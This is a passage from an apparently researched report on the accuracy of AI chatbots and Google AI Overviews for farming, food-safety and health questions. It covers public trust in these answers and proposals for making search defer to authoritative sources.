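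GROW, a network of weed scientists, published a larger test in *Battle of the Bots*. Four extension scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and ExtensionBot, which the Extension Foundation built to answer from extension material. They rated each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT came first with 60% of the points, an average rating of 1.8, which is a little below "good". The others got between 51% and 56%. GROW compares 60% to a D minus, but these percentages don't measure how many answers were right.

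The bots did worst on questions about herbicide labels. The three commercial bots scored between 19% and 33%, and ExtensionBot scored 43%. All four correctly answered that farmers can use the herbicide clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, but they left out important limits, such as the grasses it doesn't kill, and none told the user to read the label. Some answers contained more direct errors. For example, DeepSeek answered that metribuzin would control atrazine-resistant pigweed because it works differently, but the two herbicides belong to the same group, so the weed may resist both.

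Restricting a bot to extension sources did not make it better overall. ExtensionBot came third with 54%, although it was the only bot that consistently linked to its sources. Its answer about killing weeds with flame was accurate but shallower than ChatGPT's. It did very well on how to tell whether herbicide resistance let a weed survive, drawing on a handful of factsheets, while the commercial bots added odd details. GROW gives no model versions, and one tester got different answers when he repeated a question, so small gaps between the bots mean little.

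Other researchers have found the same weakness with local conditions. *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (2025) tallies faults in answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, listing fertilizer or pesticide advice given without a soil test at 13.9% and failure to address the main question at only 4.1%.

In one of the most recent studies, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), agronomists rated several models' answers very highly, with no statistically significant difference between the models. The high ratings may be due to newer models or easier questions. They are a reason to doubt that GROW's scores, or the much worse ones from 2023, reflect the quality of advice a farmer would get today.

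### Recorded errors

The recorded cases also mostly involve chatbots or identification apps. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported that a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, had asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and pests. He followed its advice without checking it and lost nearly 25 acres of sesame seedlings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, he trusted the chatbot because its advice had worked for months. Good advice about routine jobs is weak evidence that a chatbot will get a herbicide mixture right.

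Wild mushrooms are the clearest danger to people. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) says that people who relied solely on AI identification had become severely ill and been hospitalized. 404 Media reported that FungiFriend, a chatbot added to a Facebook group of 13,500 mushroom hunters, suggested sautéing a potentially dangerous species in butter. South Korea's agriculture and forestry agencies have since warned people not to rely on AI to decide whether a wild mushroom is edible, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026). Only 17% of the country's native mushroom species are confirmed edible. The OECD entry records no poisoning caused by AI.

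One of the mushroom cases involves pictures in Google Search rather than an AI Overview. In *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'*, 404 Media found that searches for some species returned AI-generated pictures that looked nothing like the real mushroom. A forager could compare her find with a fake picture, and checking the text of a summary would not catch the error.

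The record on AI canning advice consists of warnings. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026) warns readers not to be fooled by AI-generated information that looks reliable, but describes no particular mistake. American laboratories confirmed a median of only 19 cases of foodborne botulism a year between 2001 and 2017, so even one extra case would matter. As with the health errors, though, it would be hard to trace that case to an AI summary.

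### Two views of a lost visit

Schultes says that people who get extension information through an AI assistant without visiting the site "may actually represent your mission being fulfilled", even though they don't appear in its visitor counts. UGA CAES likewise describes its web content as source material for answers that people read elsewhere. On this view, the Georgia blueberry grower received the service that taxpayers paid for even if she didn't click through to the site.

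Oklahoma's county extension offices will test the dial gauge on a pressure canner. If the gauge reads two pounds too high, the canner runs too cool even when the cook follows the altitude table exactly. An AI summary cannot test the gauge, and a reader who never reaches an extension page may not learn that the county office can.

Local staff also correct mistakes that people don't know they have made. In the Franklin County Times' *Canning* (2025), an Alabama extension specialist named Hill says she gets many calls from people who have boiled their green beans for two or three hours, and she can tell them that the jars are unsafe. These callers thought their method worked, so they might never have typed a question that would have produced a warning. Adjesiwor expects this kind of personal contact to become more important to extension as AI improves.

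The effect on funding is the least tested part of the argument, since no extension service seems to have published evidence that falling website visits have reduced its funding. A service could also justify its funding with soil tests, workshop attendance or phone calls, which reflect a local office's work better than page views do.

Both views could be right about different questions. Losing the visit matters little when somebody wants the spacing for tomato plants, but it may matter much more when the question involves pesticides or canning, or when the reader has described the problem wrongly. The optimistic view also assumes that the answer was correct for the reader's location, which a university cannot check from its analytics.

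### What an audit would need to measure

An audit could start with real questions. *MIRAGE* (2025), a test for AI models, draws on Ask Extension, a national service where the public sends questions to university experts. Its records include the expert's reply and may include the date and place, which an auditor needs to judge whether advice fits. *AgMMU* (2025) draws on 108,231 conversations between the public and extension or university experts. The conversations go back to 2013, so experts would have to recheck old answers, especially on pesticides. Models may also have been trained on them, which is a reason to add new questions.

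The auditors would have to ask Google the same question from several places. Someone in Denver and someone in Savannah may both type "how long to pressure can green beans", but with a dial gauge the Denver cook needs 13 pounds of pressure and the Savannah cook needs 11. An answer should pass in Denver only if it gives the right pressure for that altitude or makes clear that the reader must look it up. The auditors would also need to repeat each search in different months, since a planting date that is correct in March may be useless in September.

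Average scores would hide the errors that matter most. Under a points system like HealthBench's, a summary of canning instructions that gave the right jar size, packing method and processing time but omitted altitude could score 80%. An answer about canning, pesticides or mushrooms should fail if it omits a safety condition, even if the rest is correct. Auditors should record separately whether the condition was visible before the reader pressed "Show more".

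An audit limited to typed questions and AI Overviews would miss many of the questions people ask extension offices about diseased leaves and unknown insects. Users in the filtered *MIRAGE* data typically attached one to three pictures to a question, and Google sends searches with a photograph to AI Mode.

The auditors would also have to grade the source readers would otherwise have used, which might be a county extension page or a blog with a dangerous recipe. They could note whether each summary cited an extension service, and which state's. If an answer for a Michigan gardener cited Georgia's extension service, that service would gain visibility, but the gardener could still get the wrong date.

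## Whether people trust the summaries and act on them

A wrong answer about canning or cancer does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. Pollsters have asked people how much they trust AI answers, and researchers have watched what people do on a results page, but almost no one has studied what readers then did about their health. Each of these measures is a poor predictor of the others. Someone may tell a pollster that they distrust AI, but still cancel a medical appointment after reading an AI summary about their blood test.

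### What people tell pollsters

The most widely quoted figure is that nearly two-thirds of Americans find AI-generated health information reliable. It comes from a survey that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran from April 15 to 28, 2025, with a nationally representative panel of 1,653 adults. The question was "how reliable have you found health information provided in responses generated by AI?" Of those who answered, 55% chose "somewhat reliable" and 8% "very reliable". Another 25% chose one of the two unfavorable answers, and 12% weren't sure.

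The center's news release attributes the 63% to "most Americans", but its tables, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W24 AI and PCP Items* (2025), give a base of only 1,032 people. These were apparently the people who had seen an AI response at the top of their search results, and they made up 57% of all adults. The share of all adults who had seen such responses and found them reliable is therefore much smaller:

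0.57 × 63% ≈ 36%

By the same calculation, fewer than 5% of adults had found them very reliable.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults about summaries on any subject. Among people who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or no trust. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. People with high incomes were more trusting (63%) than those with low incomes (50%).

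Many people who doubt the summaries still read them. In February 2026, 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). The share was 72% among people under 30 and lowest among those aged 65 and over. Among people who search for health information online, 49% of those aged 65 and over said they had seen an AI response, compared with 75% of those aged 35 to 49, according to the Annenberg survey. Part of this gap may come from differences in what the two groups search for, but some older people have probably read a summary without recognizing it.

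People who have recently used AI for health advice trust it far more than people who have not. The health policy organization KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. Of those who had used AI tools for advice about their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted such tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of other adults. Some of this difference existed before they used the tools, because people who trust a chatbot are more likely to open one. An AI Overview appears whether or not the reader would have chosen to use AI, so its readers must include many people from the less trusting group. KFF also notes that 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine, and that many of them may have received AI answers without looking for them.

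The same pollsters have asked about doctors and health agencies, though in different words.

| Poll | Subject | Who answered | Favorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, April 2025 | Health information in AI responses | People who had apparently seen them | 63% reliable (8% very) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, April 2025 | The CDC | All adults | 66% confident (21% very) |
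| Annenberg Public Policy Center, April 2025 | Own doctor, nurse or other provider | Adults | 90% confident |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Search summaries on any subject | People who had come across them | 53% at least some trust (6% a lot) |
| KFF, early 2026 | AI tools for health information | Users for physical health | 69% trust |
| KFF, early 2026 | AI tools for health information | Non-users | 18% trust |

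In the Annenberg survey, 63% said they had found AI responses reliable, close to the 66% who were confident that the CDC was providing trustworthy information. The comparison is loose because the questions measured different things. People were more than twice as likely to be very confident in the CDC as to call AI responses very reliable.

On a stricter measure of trust, government health agencies and AI chatbots score closer together, and both far below doctors. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 for *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* and asked them to rate the sources they used. About 65% of those who got information from health care providers called it extremely or very accurate, and 48% said the same of websites such as WebMD and the Mayo Clinic. For government health agencies, the share was 29% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans.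 For AI chatbots, it was 18%, according to Healthcare Dive.

All these polls are American, and none included questions about extension services. People in Britain, where the charities have complained most about the summaries, may answer differently.

### Doubting a summary and reading on

Watching people search can show what they do when they doubt a summary, which polls can't. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) met 27 people in the summer and fall of 2024 and asked them to explain aloud, as they searched, what they saw, what they clicked and why. Everyone looked up whether the herb St. John's wort works for depression, then a question of their own, such as whether to take statins or how to treat a jellyfish sting. They used Google first, then ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

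About a third of the participants commented on Google's AI Overviews, and five said they skipped them. Most of those who read them were skeptical, often because they saw no sources. Nobody reported stopping at the summary, and one participant said, "I read it, but then I go down to the results".

By contrast, browsing records from Agarwal and Sen's experiment show that 72% of searches with a visible summary ended without a click to an outside website. The Annenberg survey appears more consistent with the interviews. In it, 65% of respondents said they always or often click through to websites or other resources after reading an AI response, and only 8% said they rarely or never do.

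These findings are easier to reconcile if we count people and searches separately. Suppose a man makes ten health searches in a month. He settles nine quick questions from the summary, but opens six pages for the tenth, about a lump in his neck. He may truthfully recall reading beyond the summaries, while a log would show that 90% of his searches ended without a click. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports both counts from an experiment. About 42% of participants who received citations checked at least one, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers.

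Memory probably widens the gap, because a search that ended in ten seconds is hard to recall. The interview probably widens it too, because Wardle and colleagues sat beside people they had asked to research a question and prompted them to say whether they trusted what they found. Few people in that setting would read two lines and say they had finished. The researchers did not record the screens, so they relied partly on what participants chose to mention. People can also keep reading without clicking, by scrolling through the text under the ordinary links, and a click log would not record that.

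The interviews also covered only 27 people, 20 of whom had a university degree. The researchers recruited acquaintances and other loose connections in the northeastern United States. If the five who skipped the summaries were among the nine or so who mentioned them, the finding that most readers doubted the summaries is based on about four people. The interviews took place soon after AI Overviews launched, when news stories about their advice to eat rocks were recent, and one participant cited that advice as a reason to scroll past the summaries.

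The interviews are better evidence than the logs of why people sometimes click, though not of how often they do. Wardle and colleagues found that trust was only part of the reason. Fifteen participants used information from AI tools despite their doubts when it helped them search further, for instance by supplying a keyword. Many said they would check more carefully if the problem were serious. Nobody has tested this with browsing records from health searches alone.

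### How labels and links change trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment on what makes a generated answer believable. In it, 4,927 people representative of the US population read answers to nine queries, including one on how often adults need vaccines. The text came from real AI Overviews, but some participants saw it presented as an AI answer and others saw the same information as ordinary search results. Participants then rated it for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness.

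On average, people trusted the information less when they believed AI had produced it, and they were less willing to share it with a friend. This supports what people tell pollsters. But adding links to references raised trust in the AI version, and broken, irrelevant or invented links raised it about as much as valid ones. The links had a larger effect on people with less education, who initially distrusted AI more than college graduates did.

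Li and Aral also tried highlighting the passages where the model was more or less certain. Participants who saw the highlighting trusted the answers less, even when it signaled high confidence. Telling participants that most other users had found an answer helpful raised trust, although the researchers had picked the percentage at random.

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues in March 2024, 303 paid participants each put ten questions of their choice to a website. The website passed the questions to GPT-4, cut the answers to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer. Others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax. After each answer, participants rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 10.

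People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations did no better than one. This result is less certain than it looks, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. Random links earned lower ratings than relevant ones, though Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust. Li and Aral found no penalty for bad links, perhaps because an invented reference can look plausible, while a link to a page on another subject often looks wrong.

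Even the relevant links in this experiment were added after GPT-4 had written its answer, so readers could not use them to learn where the answer came from. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the cited pages supported only an estimated 57% of the cited statements in health summaries. If links make readers more confident whether or not they support the text, that confidence will often be misplaced.

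To check a citation in the Ding experiment, participants only had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but seeing an irrelevant address might instead have caused a reader to lower her rating. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them but clicked more. People may click because they are suspicious or because they want to know more, so click rates are a weak measure of trust.

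### Whether a summary changes people's minds

A reader can distrust AI in general and still come away with the summary's view. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this with 2,004 Americans in April 2025. (A different team audited trending searches.) Participants looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results on its topic, with four emphasizing benefits, four emphasizing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries drew on the listed results, so they added no new information.

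Afterwards, participants answered questions on six-point scales. The table compares their answers with those of people who saw no summary. Negative numbers are shifts toward the view that a summary about harms supports.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use or support it | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
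| Views on policy | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.34 |

The shifts in attitude are modest. Assuming that the answers follow a bell curve, a random person shown the summary of benefits would have a more favorable view than a random person shown no summary about 57% of the time. Still, people saw the short text only once, with the opposing arguments on the same page. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI were generally easier to persuade.

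A summary at the top changed attitudes more than the same summary in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Participants didn't trust the summary more when it was at the top, so greater trust doesn't seem to explain the effect on attitudes.

The summaries were deliberately one-sided, and a real AI Overview on raw milk might give both sides or follow the official warning. Participants had no question of their own and couldn't click on anything. The researchers measured intentions within minutes and did not check what anybody later drank. The experiment shows that a slanted summary can influence people, but not how often Google's summaries do.

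None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the medical advice. Tangermann's *Google's AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous "Health" Advice* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that did include inaccurate advice. Participants judged low-accuracy AI answers to medical questions to be valid, trustworthy and complete. They also showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" and to seek care they didn't need. The charities' examples mostly concern delayed treatment and leave out the harm of unnecessary care. Tangermann does not describe any test with a page of search results, where participants would have had a second source in view.

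In Pew's October 2025 survey, half of Americans said they found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate. This is another reason not to treat the satisfaction ratings in Agarwal and Sen's experiment as a sign of accuracy.

### From the results page to the doctor

KFF's poll from early 2026 comes closest to measuring what people do about their health. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and had not followed up, about twice the share of older adults.

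These figures don't show that AI kept anybody away from a doctor. Someone who asks about a cold may not need an appointment. Others turned to AI because they couldn't get care. Among users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Because the poll asked about AI tools and chatbots, it probably missed many people who had read an AI Overview and didn't think of that as using AI.

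Distrust doesn't necessarily stop people from acting on what they read. KFF describes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, based on a 2024 national survey. In the survey, 78% of social media users said they believed health information on social media was false or misleading, yet 21.6% had made at least one health decision because of something they had seen there. People may distrust a platform in general but make an exception for a post that seems to fit their own case. A search summary written in reply to their own question could have the same appeal, but nobody seems to have studied this.

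In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. Doctors admitted him to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. They learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established exactly what he had read there. No study seems to have followed a group of people from reading an AI Overview to making a decision about their health.

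### Trust in the bodies underneath

Health agencies also worry that people who get official advice through AI summaries will trust the agencies less. No study seems to have shown this. Confidence in American agencies has fallen while the summaries have spread, but the timing suggests other causes.

Since 2023, the Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked its panel the same question about whether each source is providing trustworthy information on public health. The August 2026 figures come from its survey of 1,904 adults (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

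| Survey | CDC | Food and Drug Administration | National Institutes of Health | Own doctor or other provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 73% | 72% | 73% | 87% |
| July 2024 | 75% | 75% | 76% | 89% |
| September 2024 | 72% | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| January–February 2025 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| April 2025 | 66% | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| August 2026 | 61% | 59% | 61% | 87% |

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, between the first two surveys, but confidence in the agencies did not fall that summer. It fell between September 2024 and early February 2025, around the change of administration, and kept falling. The share of people "very confident" in the CDC dropped from 29% in September 2024 to 13% in August 2026. The center links the decline to President Trump's second term and to Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointment as health secretary.

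Other polls fit this explanation. In March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 67% of Americans had confidence in the career scientists at the federal health agencies, and 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. KFF (2026) found that Republicans' trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell during the pandemic, before the summaries existed, and that Democrats' trust fell after Trump's reelection. By mid-2026, 51% of adults trusted the CDC for reliable health information, about the same as in January, while 86% trusted their own doctor.

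The summaries could still be having a slow effect that these trends don't show. Summaries were less common in 2024 than they are now. Steady confidence in doctors also doesn't rule out an effect on agencies, because a summary replaces an agency's web page more directly than it replaces an appointment. KFF also finds that people who often use AI or social media for health information are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. But people who already doubt vaccines may seek out those sources, and the figure doesn't separate AI from social media.

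The experiments don't settle the matter either. Xu, Dash and colleagues invented the web addresses on their pages so that the reputations of real organizations wouldn't affect the answers. Li and Aral asked about trust in the answer, as did Ding and colleagues. Researchers could adapt the design of *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), in which participants saw mock Google pages about Covid-19 and rated the trustworthiness of individual results, in some cases with misinformation on the same page. They could show people a real CDC result under an accurate summary, under a wrong one and with no summary, and compare participants' ratings of the CDC.

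AI summaries could strengthen or weaken trust in the institutions whose advice they repeat. A correct summary may remind readers that good advice comes from the NHS, or let them forget it if the summary leaves out the name. Summaries seem most likely to damage trust when they attach a respected name to something false. A parent who bought an unsafe sleep product because an AI Overview falsely described a partnership with The Lullaby Trust might well blame the charity when she found out.

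## Proposals to make search defer to authoritative sources

Researchers and health bodies have proposed that Google change what it shows for questions where a wrong answer could do harm. Most of their proposals are forms of source deference, a rule that search should prefer, quote or give way to authoritative sources on such questions. The mildest form is a clearer warning. Stronger forms would have Google write its summaries mainly or only from official and academic pages, quote those pages word for word, or show no summary at all.

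The case of the parent who asked whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head is a good test of each form. The summary she received included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the pages it cited.

### Clearer warnings

British health organizations asked for mandatory warnings in their November 2026 letter. If a warning appeared at the top of the summary, the parent would learn, before reading anything about concussion, that a machine wrote the answer.

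Li and Aral's experiment suggests that a warning would make readers trust a summary a little less, but they would not know which part to distrust. In the Northwestern audit, about one in twenty summaries on emergency questions failed to recommend care with appropriate urgency. A warning on every summary might protect some readers of the faulty ones, but it would also give readers of the rest a reason to doubt good advice. Many people might not read the warning, since British civil servants have watched users skip similar banners on government pages.

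A specific warning, such as "these ranges apply to adult men", would be more useful, but a system able to identify the missing condition could include it in the answer instead.

Agnoli and colleagues also want to teach people to check a summary against its sources. Menczer and his co-authors give users similar advice but concede that it leaves the checking to a public "poorly equipped to assess medical content".

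### Better sources

The Northwestern team mainly recommends that Google hold AI Overviews to at least the standard it uses to rank health pages. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini could do this by preferring academic and government sites to consumer ones. Menczer and colleagues propose a stricter rule: search engines and chatbots would treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources vetted by professional medical societies. Their complaint that AI platforms now handle a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours is exaggerated for AI Overviews, because Google says it applies a higher bar to health and the summaries usually recognize an emergency.

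Under either rule, the summary about a child's bumped head would draw more on hospitals and health services and less on commercial publishers. But the model would still write the text, so it could still add the instruction to keep the child awake.

The audits suggest that deferring to authoritative sources would bring only a small improvement. In the Northwestern data, source quality was barely related to accuracy. Xu and colleagues found little connection between good sources and well-supported claims, and reasoned that without one the problem "cannot be fixed at the sourcing layer alone". A vetted list of sources might have kept out the fasting advice, but not the outdated charity fee, which came from GOV.UK.

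These results don't rule out a larger gain from a strict list. The correlations come from summaries that draw on fairly similar mixtures of pages, and the checklists behind them measure how open a page is about how it was made, not whether its medical information is correct. A better test would give the same model the same questions twice, once with the whole web and once with only vetted pages, and have doctors grade both sets of answers. The closest existing result is discouraging, since ExtensionBot, which answers from university extension material, came third of four in the weed scientists' test. However, its underlying model may also have been weaker.

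Someone would have to decide who belongs on the list of authoritative sources. A medical society can sensibly judge pages on head injury but not on pressure canning, where the US Department of Agriculture and the state extension services have the expertise. A small charity that publishes the best page on a rare cancer may wait months for approval. Each country would also need its own version of the list.

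### Quoting word for word

Few people have campaigned for search engines to quote authoritative sources, but the idea has several precedents. Google's featured snippets already copy a passage from a single page. In 2015, Google began to show boxes of basic facts about common illnesses, which doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic had checked. Its health panels in Britain later carried text from the NHS website.

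YouTube took a lighter approach in 2021, when it began to label videos from accredited health organizations and group them together in searches on health topics. The label identifies a qualified publisher but does not certify each claim in the video. Since AI Overviews cite YouTube more than any other site on health questions, Google could use the same accreditation to decide which videos a summary may draw on.

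Under a quotation rule, the parent might see the NHS's list of danger signs in its original order, with the date of its last review. The model could not add an instruction because it would not be writing anything. The rule would therefore remove unsupported statements almost by definition, which a preference for better sources cannot do.

If Google quoted official pages word for word, it would still choose the page and decide where to cut the passage. It would have repeated the old charity fee from the neglected GOV.UK page, and it could omit the altitude table when quoting the canning guide. The Department for Education's test, that each paragraph be safe on its own, would matter even more.

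Quotation also loses the main advantage of a generated answer, its ability to fit the particular question. A mixed design could quote an agency's list of danger signs in full and generate only the text around it. Nobody seems to have tested this design on health searches. The agency would get the credit but would probably still lose the visit, because a reader who has the full list has little reason to open the page.

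### Showing no summary

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch off AI Overviews when questions "become too complex or risky", or to decline to give advice and refer the person to a doctor. They call this an easy step. Google has already done it for some searches about liver tests.

Their own data suggest it would be harder than they imply. They sorted their questions by risk and by complexity, which they measured by the number of items in the doctors' marking scheme.

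| Group of questions | Number of questions | Points earned for accuracy and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,279 | 26.7% |
| Medium risk | 1,612 | 43.4% |
| High risk | 720 | 52.4% |
| Low complexity | 379 | 76.7% |
| Medium complexity | 398 | 28.8% |
| High complexity | 2,834 | 35.7% |

The summaries scored best on the high-risk questions, so a rule withholding them for those questions would remove the highest-scoring summaries. Much of that lead comes from the emergency questions. Without the items about referral to care, the high-risk score falls to 35.9%, below the 41.3% for medium risk but still above the 22.5% for low risk.

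A rule for complex questions would have to define complexity. The audit's definition would remove the summary from 78% of the sample, and Google could not apply that definition to live searches because it has no marking scheme to count when someone types a question. Google could use length or wording instead, but wording can easily hide the risk, as it did in the searches about spying and liver tests.

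A simpler rule would withhold any summary that cites no sources. It would be easy to apply but would probably not improve accuracy, since the summaries without citations scored about as well as the rest.

If Google withheld its AI summary from a search about a child's bumped head, the parent would see the ordinary links first. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the summaries increased clicks to outside websites, mostly through the top few results. In health searches, those results often come from institutions. Withholding summaries is the only form of deference with experimental evidence that it would return visits to the sites listed below them. Still, more than half of the searches with a hidden summary ended without an outside click.

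Some parents would ask a chatbot instead. Menczer and his co-authors cite a KFF poll of people who had used AI for health advice, in which 65% said a major reason was wanting quick information and 36% said a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. A chatbot is faster than a page of links and more private than a doctor's office. Marcos Fernández-Pichel, one of the researchers who compared search engines with older language models, said in Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* that 10% to 15% of the models' answers were inaccurate, which he considered too high for health information.

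An invented example shows what Google would need to know. Suppose that official pages lead 2% of parents to underestimate an emergency, and that chatbots and forums mislead 10%. The summaries failed on about 5% of emergency questions. If *x* is the share of parents who turn to a chatbot or forum when the summary disappears, withholding does neither harm nor good when:

2% × (1 − *x*) + 10% × *x* = 5%

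This gives *x* = 37.5%. Withholding the summary would reduce mistakes overall if the share were smaller than this, and increase them if it were larger. Nobody has published real figures for any of these quantities. Google could measure part of *x* by checking how many people continue to AI Mode when no AI Overview appears.

Referring everyone to a doctor creates a different problem, because a fixed line of text would give every parent the same advice. Many bumps on the head need no appointment, but a child who can't be woken afterwards needs an ambulance.

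### When an agency's own page becomes unreliable

Every rule that gives agencies priority depends on their pages being right. In November 2025, the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, which had said that studies showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes the new text as "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". According to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*, the revised page also said that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence.

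The change followed no new finding that vaccines cause autism. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* reported that scientists say the suggestion has no basis in evidence. The new wording echoes the views of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A spokesman for his department, Andrew Nixon, told CBS News that it was a "common-sense update" because studies had not definitively ruled out a link. But studies cannot rule out every conceivable link between two things. The new wording would fit almost any harm that researchers have looked for and failed to find, so it tells parents very little about the evidence.

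The CDC also contradicted itself. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed on the page with an asterisk because Kennedy had promised a senator that such statements would remain. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that a separate CDC page for parents still said that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism".

Suppose a parent asks Google whether vaccines cause autism. If Google merely preferred government sites, the summary might repeat the new claim or blend it with the old one. If Google quoted the CDC word for word, it would print the misleading sentence under the agency's name. If Google withheld the summary, the parent might still find the CDC page among the top links. A website checklist like the Northwestern team's, which automatically gave government pages credit for authority, would also miss the change.

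A summary drawn from many sources could do better in this case because most of them would disagree with the new CDC page. Fernández-Pichel told Vaccines Today that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained before the change, answered that there was "no credible scientific evidence" for a link. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI Overviews on this question before and after November 2025, so it isn't known whether the CDC's new wording has appeared in them.

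The damage could be considerable because uncertain people are the most likely to be swayed by an official page. By April 2025, 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025). KFF found that most people were uncertain rather than firmly convinced.

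The proposal from Menczer and his co-authors would handle this case better than simply preferring government sites, because medical societies would vet the sources. The American Academy of Pediatrics publicly condemned the CDC's change and could have removed the page from an approved list. Google could also require agreement among several independent bodies, such as the NHS, the World Health Organization and a national medical society, before it treated a claim as settled.

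Agreement among agencies is an imperfect test of reliability because they can all be slow to change their advice. In early 2020 the CDC advised healthy people against wearing masks, and it reversed that advice in April. The first agency to correct an error like this would look unreliable until the others caught up. Agencies in different countries also disagree for good reasons, as Britain and the United States do on cervical screening tests. When a major agency disagrees with the others, it is probably safest to show the disagreement and have a qualified person review the question. This is practical for a few hundred important questions but not for every search.

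### Records, researchers and liability

Menczer and his co-authors argue that nobody can govern harm that leaves no record. They want people to have a right to retrieve their own health exchanges with AI systems, so that the parent could show a doctor the exact text she read. They also want a system like the one for reporting drug side effects, where investigators collect and examine reports to find patterns that no single doctor could see. AI companies would contribute by disclosing exchanges they had flagged internally.

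A reporting system depends on readers suspecting an error. Google already collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on AI Overviews and considers them effective against systematic accuracy problems, according to *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. But a man wrongly told by an AI Overview that his liver results are normal may well give it a thumbs-up. Doctors would be better able to notice the mistake if they routinely asked patients what they had read.

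Reports also give the number of errors without the number of searches. Fifty complaints about a summary would be far more worrying after a thousand searches than after ten million. Menczer and his co-authors also recommend giving independent researchers access to Google's records, which could let them find the number of searches. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, but the companies have fallen well short of complying. Such access would also expose sensitive searches, so the rules would have to specify who may see which data.

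The same authors propose extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance. They also propose denying harmful AI-generated health content the protection of Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have not settled whether that protection covers AI summaries.

Menczer and his co-authors point to a German ruling as a first step. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating false statements that AI Overviews had made about particular publishers. The court reasoned that the summaries combine and rewrite material into new statements, so those statements are Google's own. It also rejected the argument that Google is not responsible for an answer if it advises users to verify it. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, but the reasoning would apply equally to a health summary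 with a disclaimer at the end.

Liability might simply lead Google to withhold more health summaries, since it would be hard to sue over a summary that Google didn't show. It is uncertain where readers would go instead. A patient who sued would also have to prove what she had read and that it caused her injury, which she could rarely do unless companies kept the proposed records.

### What a website can opt out of

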